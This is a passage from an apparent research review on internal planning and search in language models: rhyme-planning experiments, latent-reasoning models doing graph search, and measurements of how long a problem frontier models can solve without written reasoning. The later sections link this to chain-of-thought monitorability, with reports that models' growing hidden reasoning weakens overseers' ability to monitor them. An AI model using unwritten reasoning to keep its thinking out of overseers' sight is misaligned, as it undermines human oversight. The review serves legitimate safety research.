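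This result seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that backward planning is mostly absent. Differences in the tests' sensitivity may explain part of this. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model, so it could find the new rhyme whatever the second line said. A small contribution from the second line's wording would therefore be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of information about the rhyme, but their test also counts help from the last few words before it, as when "in the" leads to "night". Both results are compatible with models that prepare for the rhyme weakly and late, without building the whole line around it.

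### Rhyme information that models hold but don't use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest example of why a probe alone cannot establish that a model plans. Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, then tested them on another 200. That word came, on average, about eight tokens after the line break.

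In the larger models, probes at the line break did well, and much better than probes on the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. This advantage grew with model size in all three families, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. But in ordinary prose, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. It would be reasonable to conclude from this evidence that large models store a plan at the line break.

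Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in either "fright" or "fear", and both prompts continued with "and hoped that". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run at one position and counted how often the completion rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five such pairs and generated 20 completions for each.

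When they patched all layers at once, the results for some of the models were:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In each of the other 13 models, patching that position produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. In Gemma-3-12B, probes could predict the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the next word, yet replacing everything the model had computed at the line break changed none of the 100 completions to the new rhyme. The model got the rhyme from the earlier word instead.

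One explanation is that, at the line break, the model attends to the preceding word and copies information about it, whether or not any later computation uses that information. A probe detects this copy, but when the model chooses a rhyme, it attends to the original word, much as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Such a model has information about the word it must rhyme with, but it has not necessarily chosen a rhyme in advance. The patching test could still miss a backup copy that the model uses only when it cannot read the original word.

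Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break partway through its layers. Patching the rhyme word had a strong effect in the early layers, but this effect fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect of patching the line break rose. At layer 33, patching the line break alone produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and their rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

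Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. Ma and Rui changed only the activations at the rhyme word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting just those outputs into an unaltered run produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads and the feed-forward operations had no effect.

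Even Gemma-3-27B depends only partly on the line break. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in the model from attending to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when it could read either one, but not when both were blocked. Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from the others, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger. Maar and colleagues could also steer the smaller Gemma-2-9B at the line break, though Ma and Rui didn't test that model.

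Hanna and Ameisen also found, in a story-writing task, that models made little use of information that probes could decode. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the outputs switched to that animal. The sentences also needed little planning, since a phrase like "a small, curious" can introduce many different animals.

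### From planning to search

Claude 3.5 Haiku does part of what a search procedure does. At the line break, it has at least two candidate rhyme words, and one of them shapes the line. When researchers suppress that word, the other shapes the line instead. The evidence for Gemma-3-27B is weaker because Ma and Rui's patches could have carried only the rhyme sound rather than a particular word.

None of these experiments shows a model rejecting a candidate and generating another. "Rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time. Features for the rhyme sound and the poem's subject could each raise the scores of suitable words, and the model could then choose the word with the highest total. This takes one round of parallel computation and could rely on learned associations between words, so it does not require a solver.

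The insertion experiments provide some evidence that the models do not check their candidates. The two Claude models wrote lines ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "light", and "mouse", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". A procedure that compared each candidate with the required sound should have rejected both words. This evidence is limited because the inserted signal may have overridden a check that normally works.

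A better test would rule out the most obvious rhyme. For example, the prompt could require a rhyme for "grab it" and forbid any mention of an animal. If features for "rabbit" became active in early layers and features for "habit" replaced them in later layers, that would suggest the model had generated a candidate and rejected it. Researchers would also need to find the component that rejects "rabbit" and show that the model writes "rabbit" when they ablate that component.

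Lindsey and colleagues showed that changing a model's planned ending changes the line it writes. To test whether the model also revises the plan itself, researchers could force it to continue from words that no longer suit the planned ending. A model that revises its plan should represent a new ending well before it reaches the last word, as the Sokoban network replaces a blocked route before moving a box.

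Even a model that passed both tests might have only a narrow solver for verse. Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads carry most of the steering effect for rhymes, but the heads that transfer rhyme information contribute little when the model chooses between "a" and "an" before answering a question, where a different head is important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with those that most improve their predictions, and do not use one mechanism for every task. Ma and Rui leave open whether the transfer they found in Gemma-3-27B occurs outside rhyme.

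## Models that reason in hidden vectors: search between the steps

An ordinary language model can send a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it as a token. Latent reasoning models instead pass hidden vectors through repeated steps, so they can use the same layers many times without writing anything. A solver could therefore loop inside such a model, and researchers have looked for search there. Most of these models are small, and several early claims about them have not held up well.

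### Two ways to add steps without text

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". At the end of a pass, the model takes the last layer's vector, which they call a thought, directly as its next input instead of choosing a token. After a set number of thoughts, the model returns to writing text.

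GPT-2 learned in stages to reason with hidden vectors. It first trained on written solutions. The next stage replaced the first written step with one or more hidden vectors, the one after that replaced the first two steps, and so on until only the answer remained in words. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the remaining text, so the vectors could contain anything that helped with that.

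The other design repeats a block of layers while the model computes a single token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model of this kind. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that can run any number of times, and two closing layers. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though only eight are distinct, as *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out.

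### A breadth-first search in one vector

A written step can name only one node of a graph at a time, but a vector can represent several nodes at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer can use this to search a graph. The prompt gives a list of one-way links, a start node and two possible goals, only one of which is reachable. Each node v has its own vector u_v, which has length one and is at right angles to the vectors of all other nodes. After c thoughts, the model's vector is

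t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c),

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable from the start in at most c steps and |V_c| is their number. Zhu and colleagues call this a superposition, by analogy with quantum mechanics. The dot product of t_c with a node's vector is positive if the node is in the set and zero if it is not.

In this small graph, the start is A and the possible goals are E and G:

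```
    A --> B --> D
    A --> C --> E
    F --> G
```

The vector starts as u_A. The first layer gathers the two ends of each link at one position. The second layer attends to links that begin at a node already in the vector, here A→B and A→C, and adds the nodes they lead to. The first thought is therefore (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3.

In the next step, this thought matches four links: A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E. Its dot product with the first node of each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, while its dot product with F, the first node of F→G, is zero. The second layer adds B, C, D and E. B and C now have too much weight because the thought already contained them. The feed-forward operation corrects this by setting all weights above a small threshold to the same value and removing the rest. The second thought is (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/√5. Its dot product is about 0.45 with E and zero with G, so the model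 answers E.

This is a breadth-first search, which explores every node at one distance before moving on to the next. A model that wrote one node at a time would have to choose between B and C, and if it chose B it would reach a dead end at D and have to go back. Zhu and colleagues' transformer needs no more thoughts than the greatest distance between any two nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes tokens takes on the order of n² steps on a graph with n nodes, though nobody has proved that that many are necessary. However, the vectors in Zhu and colleagues' construction have to get longer as the number of possible nodes grows.

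Like path merging, the construction treats all reachable nodes alike, but trained models are more selective. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on questions that took three or four steps. It answered almost all of them correctly, while a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning got about 75% right, and guessing would get 50%. At the second step, links on the path to the goal had an average attention score of 1.72, compared with 1.00 for all links at the edge of the explored region and 0.03 for links the search could not yet have reached.

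Some of this preference is expected, because training used the correct path as the target at every step. But a model trained on random nodes from the edge of the explored region developed a similar preference. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why the model keeps several routes open. In a simplified two-layer model, how strongly a thought matches links stays bounded during training, so attention does not concentrate entirely on a single link.

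### The same pattern without the loop

Hao and colleagues had already reported signs of breadth-first search in the fine-tuned GPT-2. They tested it on ProsQA, a set of graph questions written as statements about made-up categories, such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus". To see the model's candidates for the next step, they made it switch to text early. In one example, the most probable next category after one thought was "lempus", with probability 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch, so the model had apparently not ruled out that branch after the first thought.

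Coconut also scored much higher on ProsQA than a model that wrote out its reasoning. But Hao and colleagues trained control versions as well, and these make the result look different:

| Version of GPT-2 | ProsQA | GSM8K (school maths problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Writes out its reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's training stages, with a fixed "pause" token for each thought | 96.6% | 24.1% |
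| Coconut's training stages, without thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

Almost all the improvement on the graph questions comes from the staged training. The vectors passed from step to step make a clear difference only in arithmetic.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, also found the breadth-first pattern in the pause-token version, which has no loop, so the pattern can't be evidence that the loop performs a search. When they kept the loop but changed the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. When they removed the thoughts from a trained Coconut model, its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on graph questions, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The patterns that looked most like search therefore came from the task in which the model did not need its thoughts. The removal test does not rule out that the thoughts had some influence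 when present, and the team could still change some answers by strongly amplifying certain directions in them.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports that removing the thoughts from four fine-tuned pretrained models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the most prominent node at the first thought, which suggests that the models work out the answer while reading the question and then copy it from thought to thought.

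In models trained from scratch, by contrast, the thoughts gave weight to both the correct next node and its alternatives. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two goals would give 50%, so the removal probably also disrupted how the model produces an answer. Still, another result supports the superposition account, in which a vector has to hold many nodes and therefore needs more room. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, one with two layers and vectors of length 768 scored 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and vectors of length 320 scored 72.4%.

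### A forward search that survives intervention

The best evidence that a latent reasoning model learns to search comes from *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, September 2026), which compares five versions of a four-layer transformer. Cheng and Zhang trained each version from scratch on 400,000 ProsQA-style questions that needed three to six steps, then tested it on questions that needed seven to twelve. The training data for the latent versions contained no written steps.

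| Version | What it does before answering | Result on deeper graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck latent | Produces six thoughts, then answers from these alone | Best |
| Full latent | Produces six thoughts and can still read the question | Slightly behind |
| Pause token | Processes six copies of a fixed vector | Clearly worse |
| Direct | Nothing | Clearly worse |
| Chain of thought | Writes out the shortest proof | Worst |

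All five did well on graphs of the depths they had trained on, although the direct version was less reliable. The three without latent thoughts relied on clues in the training graphs. For example, the correct goal tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang redirected one or two irrelevant links to change this, the direct and pause-token versions often changed their answers, while the latent versions were much less affected. A similar clue at the nodes next to the start misled the chain-of-thought version.

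The ranking is less informative about depth than it looks, because the deeper graphs came from a different generator, designed to leave out such clues. It also doesn't show that written search generalises badly, because the chain-of-thought version learned to write only the shortest proof. It therefore had to pick the right first node before exploring anything, as in the star-graph task. The network that Ma and Sojoudi studied avoids this problem by writing down its dead ends too.

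The interventions are more convincing. Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs in which swapping the endpoints of two links at a certain depth made the start lead to the opposite goal. They copied one thought from the run on the second graph into the run on the first, let the model compute the remaining thoughts, and checked whether the answer switched. A forward search should reach links near the start first. In the bottleneck version, copying an early thought could switch the answer when the swap was near the start, but deeper swaps affected it only through later thoughts. The pattern was less clear in the full latent version. This time it was absent in the pause-token version, the control without a loop.

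Next they removed as many components as they could from the computation of the thoughts. Eight of the 20 components (attention heads and feed-forward operations) reproduced the full model's choice on 90.9% of the deeper questions, compared with 55.8% for eight picked at random. One head in the last layer finds links whose first node matches the current thought and retrieves the second node, much as in Zhu and colleagues' construction. The feed-forward operation in that layer helps add the result to the next thought.

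The model can follow twelve links with six thoughts, so it must handle more than one link per thought on average. It may do some of this work while reading the question, since Cheng and Zhang left that stage intact when they removed components. The bottleneck version has therefore learned a narrow graph solver from answers alone. This solver is a reusable loop that expands a set of reachable nodes and compares it with the possible goals.

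### Reversed answers in Huginn

Huginn is a general language model, so search in its repeated layers would be closer to a general solver. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, gave it 260 questions with four options each. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so they could pass the vector through the final layers after each of 30 repetitions and read the answer the model would have given at that point.

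The probabilities were usually spread across the options at first, then became concentrated on one. After that, the model either became more confident in that option or switched to another. When asked what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish, Huginn first gave "fish" the highest probability and later switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three repetitions in a row and a different one later did the same and became the final answer. Reversals happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the others. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

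Only 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer. If the 34% is a relative gain, the remaining cases were right about 39% of the time, so Huginn was not very good at these questions with or without a reversal. The comparison also can't show that reversing improved the answers, because the questions on which Huginn reversed may have differed from the rest.

The model also settled sooner when Cui and Ye made the choice easier by replacing the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. They write in their summary that this made the exploration phase 54% shorter, but in their detailed results, exploration took 54% more steps with plausible options than with unrelated ones, which makes it about 35% shorter with the unrelated ones.

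It is doubtful that any of this is search. The prompt supplies all four candidates, so the model doesn't have to generate any. It could score them in parallel, with simple word associations affecting the scores in the first few repetitions and information that takes longer to compute affecting them later. In that case, "fish" would lead at first and then fall behind without any procedure having checked and rejected it. Easy questions would also settle faster. When Cui and Ye removed the correct option, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 repetitions, but parallel scoring of four weakly supported options would produce the same result. They varied the options but not the activations, so they can't tell whether the model is searching or scoring in parallel. An ablation test like the one suggested for "rabbit" could distinguish the two.

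Other work on Huginn gives little sign of step-by-step reasoning. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a model working in steps should arrive at 6 before 7. Both numbers became more prominent at about the same time, and 7 was ahead in the early repetitions. Their decoding methods gave very different results from layer to layer, so they may have missed some step-by-step reasoning. But the test scores also suggest there is little of it. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 4.9% of GSM8K problems with 32 repetitions and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, it solved between 25% and 38%, depending on how strictly they marked the answers.

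Repeated updates can also make an answer worse. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network trained on puzzles, repeatedly updates two hidden states. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that on hard Sudoku puzzles it kept the right solution once it had found one. On trivial puzzles with only a row or a single cell missing, it was stable only about 75% of the time and often overwrote a correct grid. A procedure that checked its grid against the rules would have stopped once the grid was correct. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), Rodrigues and Kang found that recurrent models outperformed one-pass networks on the tasks they studied, including Sudoku and mazes. But ablating the features that seemed most important did not consistently have a larger effect than ablating random ones. Nobody has shown that recurrence improves performance by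 enabling search.

### Chains that a latent model does not complete

Graph search suits these models because a vector can follow many links in parallel. Other problems are long chains in which each result depends on the one before. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested a latent reasoning method called CODI on such chains. CODI trains one network to solve problems both with written steps and with latent thoughts, and trains the hidden vectors just before the answer to match in both cases.

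In Liang and Pan's task, the model multiplies a running result by the next number, adds one, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the numbers 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. On problems with two or three steps, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate results from the model's thoughts. Patching confirmed that the two-step model used these results, but only early on. After changing the second number, they could bring accuracy back to 100% by restoring the activations just before the first thought. Restoring later thoughts had no effect, although a probe could still read the intermediate result from them.

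In chains of four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable in the thoughts. This held for chains of 31 steps, whether the model had one thought or 20. When Liang and Pan divided by 41 instead of 50, accuracy fell sharply, and on long chains even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

The reason is that taking the remainder after division by 50 often loses information about earlier steps. If the model multiplies by 10, for instance, only five remainders are possible, and ten different earlier results lead to each. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information. A model can therefore get many answers right from the last few numbers alone. With 41, which is prime, no step loses information, so the model has to keep track of the whole chain. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task built from lookup tables, so it isn't limited to arithmetic.

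These networks were very small, with three layers in the standard version, and they may contain intermediate results that a probe can't read. But the drop in accuracy suggests that extra thoughts did not teach the model to do a long serial computation, such as a chain of eliminations in a constraint problem.

### From looped models to ordinary transformers

A vector can represent a set of nodes whether or not the model has a loop. The small transformers that learned path merging did this within a single pass, as far as their layers allowed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that each repetition in a looped model often goes through the same stages as the full stack of layers in an ordinary model.

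The loop doesn't carry over to ordinary transformers, which would need a separate copy of Cheng and Zhang's eight components for each round. If developers built frontier models with repeated layers, evidence from looped models would apply to them more directly.

Pretraining is another obstacle. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, equal mixtures of several token vectors as input. In the last layers, its predictions narrowed sharply towards one token. This tendency grew during pretraining and was absent in a network with random weights. Narrowing makes sense for a model that has to choose one token at a time, and it may be why fine-tuned models don't learn to keep several routes open in their thoughts. Models may still hold several candidates in earlier layers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit".

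None of these experiments tests whether a model reuses one solver for different kinds of problem. Aswal and colleagues trained separate models for graphs and arithmetic, and Cheng and Zhang used only graphs. To test for reuse, one could train a single looped model on both, ablate the components that follow links, and check whether its arithmetic also fails.

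## Frontier models answering without written reasoning

GPT-5.4 could trace up to seven steps in a star graph without writing anything, but star graphs are only one kind of problem. To measure how much frontier models can compute internally across many kinds, researchers make them answer immediately and compare the problems they solve with the time people need for the same problems. A model's no-CoT (no chain of thought) time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time when answering this way. It rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Researchers can't determine from test scores which procedure a model uses, but the pattern of successes and failures fits some explanations better than others.

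### From immediate answers to a time horizon

Researchers start with problems for which they know, or can estimate, how long a person would take. They then stop the model from reasoning before it answers. For Astra, the researchers behind *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a prompt that forbade planning and checking and asked for the answer as the very first token. They also confirmed that the model produced no hidden reasoning tokens. After correcting for lucky guesses, they fitted a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

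p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p(t) is the share of problems solved among those that take a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is one half for any b. The curve depends on the logarithm of time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from 30 minutes to an hour.

The numbers in this example are invented:

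| Human solving time | Problems solved by the model |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% |
| 2 minutes | 67% |
| 4 minutes | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 33% |
| 16 minutes | 20% |

A curve with h = 4 minutes and b = 1 fits these results, so the model's horizon is four minutes. The model may answer in about a second. The four minutes describe how hard the problems are for people, who may spend much of that time on reading or arithmetic that a model does in parallel.

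Measurements of this kind began in December 2025 with competition maths. The test set had 907 problems, mostly from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and from Hungarian high-school contests. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a harder American contest. Better-known problem collections were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80% to 90% of their problems regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. On the new set, its success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, it solved about half of those estimated to take three to four minutes.

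### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Stating each competition problem several times in the prompt instead of once raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Accuracy also reached 51% when the prompt contained the problem once, followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Tokens like these, which carry no information about the problem, are called filler tokens. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers.

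Filler tokens give a model more positions at which to work in parallel and store partial results, much as the tree-searching transformer stored parts of a path at commas. They don't let it perform a longer chain of steps, because they are fixed in advance and so can't carry a result back to the first layer. Repeating the problem also lets the model use the question when it processes the opening of the second copy. It can't do this in the first copy, because a position can read only earlier text.

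Adding filler affected Opus 4.5's performance, but changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that filler works as a cue, by suggesting that the prompt comes from a setting where people expect correct answers. It is less clear what the model does with the extra positions. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the whole effect could come from doing the arithmetic more reliably.

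Astra benefits more from filler. On a set of 897 competition maths problems, it scored 77.1% without filler, and counting to 500 added 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 14.6). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same filler added 3.7 points. But on a numerical test of strategic behaviour, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points.

Limited room for parallel work therefore partly explains Astra's limits in maths, as may a lack of layers or knowledge. The results also mean that a model's score without filler is a lower bound on what it can work out internally before it answers.

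### GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks

The *Think Fast* suite, which the researchers published before Astra's release, goes beyond competition maths to include science questions, puzzles, programming and other tasks. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes on this suite, with an interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. The researchers predicted, based on models released between 2019 and April 2026, that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

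In September 2026, the team tested Astra on 37 benchmarks from the suite. In 31 of them, the model gives a short answer, ideally a single token, and in the other six it writes something longer, such as a program. The model can do some of its reasoning in the text of a longer answer even without a chain of thought, so the short answers are better evidence of what one forward pass can do.

The usual method of estimating a time horizon did not work well for Astra. The model scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite has too few long tasks to show how long a task must be before Astra starts to fail. The curve fitted to the short-answer tasks was therefore very flat. It crossed 50% at 2.5 hours, but the data give no meaningful upper limit on the horizon.

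To get a usable estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of about eight minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes instead. Overall, the team thinks the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. If so, Astra reached a level in 2026 that the team had expected around 2030.

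The assumption of total failure has a large effect on this estimate. One reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict total failure. The team replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do tasks that take people days. That is reasonable, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is still arbitrary. When their number and lengths were changed, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

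The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Astra also overlap, so the horizons alone are weak evidence of progress. Direct comparison on the same benchmarks is more reliable. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and its score was 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The team used a different prompt for Astra, which may account for some of the difference, though they doubt that it matters much. The gains varied greatly:

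| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from example grids) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
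| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

These tasks all call for short answers, so a correct Sudoku answer is not a completed grid. KenKen is a related puzzle in which no number may repeat in a row or column, and the numbers in each outlined group of cells must produce a given result, such as a sum of 7.

A single horizon leaves out most of this variation. Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes in competition maths, about six minutes on ARC-AGI-2, 1.5 minutes on Sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen. The comparison suggested in an appendix is between GPT-5.5's three minutes and the median of Astra's 16 usable benchmark horizons, which is two to three minutes. This understates the progress because the usable benchmarks exclude those on which Astra is nearly perfect.

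The flatness of the curve also suggests this variation. Even with the imaginary benchmarks, b is only about 0.55, so Astra's success rate falls to 80% on tasks that take people just 1.5 minutes, but the curve still predicts about 22% on tasks ten times as long as its horizon. In the invented example, where b is 1, the figure would be 9%. The time a task takes people is a fairly poor predictor of whether Astra can do it in one pass, and the kind of task matters a great deal.

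### The UK estimate for competition maths

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. One is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, says that Astra, without writing its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

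The Institute had already given a figure of 30 minutes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on that document, reports that the Institute had limited time for the test and warned that contamination (problems or answers appearing in the training data) might have inflated the result. Opus 4.5's results on older maths collections showed that this risk is real. But Astra's score in competition maths also roughly doubled on the *Think Fast* suite, which another team ran, so contamination could explain the whole jump only if it affected both sets of problems.

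Adding Astra's 40 minutes in maths to the *Think Fast* trend would overstate the growth, because the trend averages over many subjects and maths is one of Astra's best. Going from GPT-5.5's three minutes across all subjects to Astra's 40 minutes in maths is a thirteenfold increase, but the Institute's figures for maths alone give an increase of a little under sevenfold.

The human times aren't directly comparable either. A strong competition student works faster than an average one, so the same problem can count as 20 minutes on one scale and 40 on another. So even within maths, the suite's estimate of 24 minutes and the Institute's of 40 don't necessarily conflict.

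### Pretraining loss and Astra's design

Part of the growth seems to come from better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave two such tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both measures.

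Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study for OpenAI, that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. The researchers expect the trend to continue as developers build more intelligent systems. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also presents evidence that perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought are strongly correlated, and urges all frontier developers to publish both figures for their models.

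The correlation makes sense because next-token prediction is a test of answering without written reasoning. When a document contains "37 × 24 = 888" with no working, a model has to do the multiplication within a forward pass to predict the result. But a model can also lower its perplexity by learning facts, names and common phrases, so the correlation doesn't show whether the models are gaining knowledge or better methods. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, so they may have more layers in which to compute.

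Astra also differs from earlier models in using recurrent depth, which means sending the vectors through some of the same layers more than once, as Huginn does. draganover cites a news report that describes Astra as a looped transformer, while *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that it makes only limited use of the technique. Repeating layers could let Astra reuse one copy of a solver within a pass, though how much this helps depends on which layers repeat and how often.

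OpenAI attributes the growth in what Astra can do without written reasoning to a general increase in capability, not to changes in the architecture. The commentary disputes this. It estimates from Astra's general ability that the maths horizon should be five to nine minutes, and concludes from the 30 minutes in the system card that something else contributed. The gap is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation, but an informal extrapolation can't identify the cause. OpenAI could isolate the effect of recurrent depth by training a version of the model without it and comparing the two at equal perplexity.

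Huginn has a loop but does poorly at school maths without written reasoning, so a loop is not enough by itself. Astra scored 97% on GSM1k, a set of similar problems, but it is also far more capable in every other respect.

### More knowledge, more narrow solvers or a shared solver

The growth could be due to the models storing more knowledge, having more and better narrow solvers, or having developed a solver that works on many kinds of problem.

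Knowledge probably accounts for some of the improvement. A model that has learned more science will answer more GPQA Diamond questions correctly, and one that recognises a type of maths problem can skip the search for a method. But some of Astra's largest gains were on tasks where facts help least. It gained more than 50 points on both versions of ARC-AGI, where the model must infer an unfamiliar rule from examples in the prompt, compared with ten on crosswords, which depend heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge. The effect of filler tokens also suggests that knowledge isn't the full explanation, since a list of numbers gives a model no new knowledge of maths.

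Narrow solvers would explain why the results are so uneven. Astra's horizon in competition maths is nearly a hundred times its horizon on KenKen. Astra scored 100% on the arithmetic benchmark, so its difficulty with KenKen probably lies in combining the constraints. High scores on particular puzzles are also weak evidence of a general solver, because even a network as small as Leela can look ahead in chess, and a frontier model has ample room for a similar mechanism alongside many others.

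The best argument for a shared solver is that so many scores rose together. GPT-5.5 scored between 44% and 63% on causal reasoning, chains of lookups and Sally-Anne problems (stories in which a character has a false belief about where something is), while Astra scored at least 99% on all three. Each task may require the model to follow a series of connections through the prompt, so one improved mechanism for doing this could have raised all three scores. That mechanism would be broader than a narrow solver, but still far from general.

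Greater depth could have had the same effect without any shared mechanism. If a model has more layers, or repeats some of them, each of its separate solvers can carry out more steps. Better training could also improve many solvers at once. Narrow solvers that can carry out more steps are therefore the simplest explanation of both the broad improvement and the remaining gaps.

The gaps don't rule out a shared solver, however. When Astra can reason in text, it can solve constraint puzzles it has never seen, including every Snowflake Sudoku in the test by Davis and colleagues. Its low Sudoku score in a single pass therefore doesn't show that it lacks a method, because the pass may have too few layers for a long chain of eliminations. The Sudoku network that Davis and colleagues built similarly did far worse without its repeated layers.

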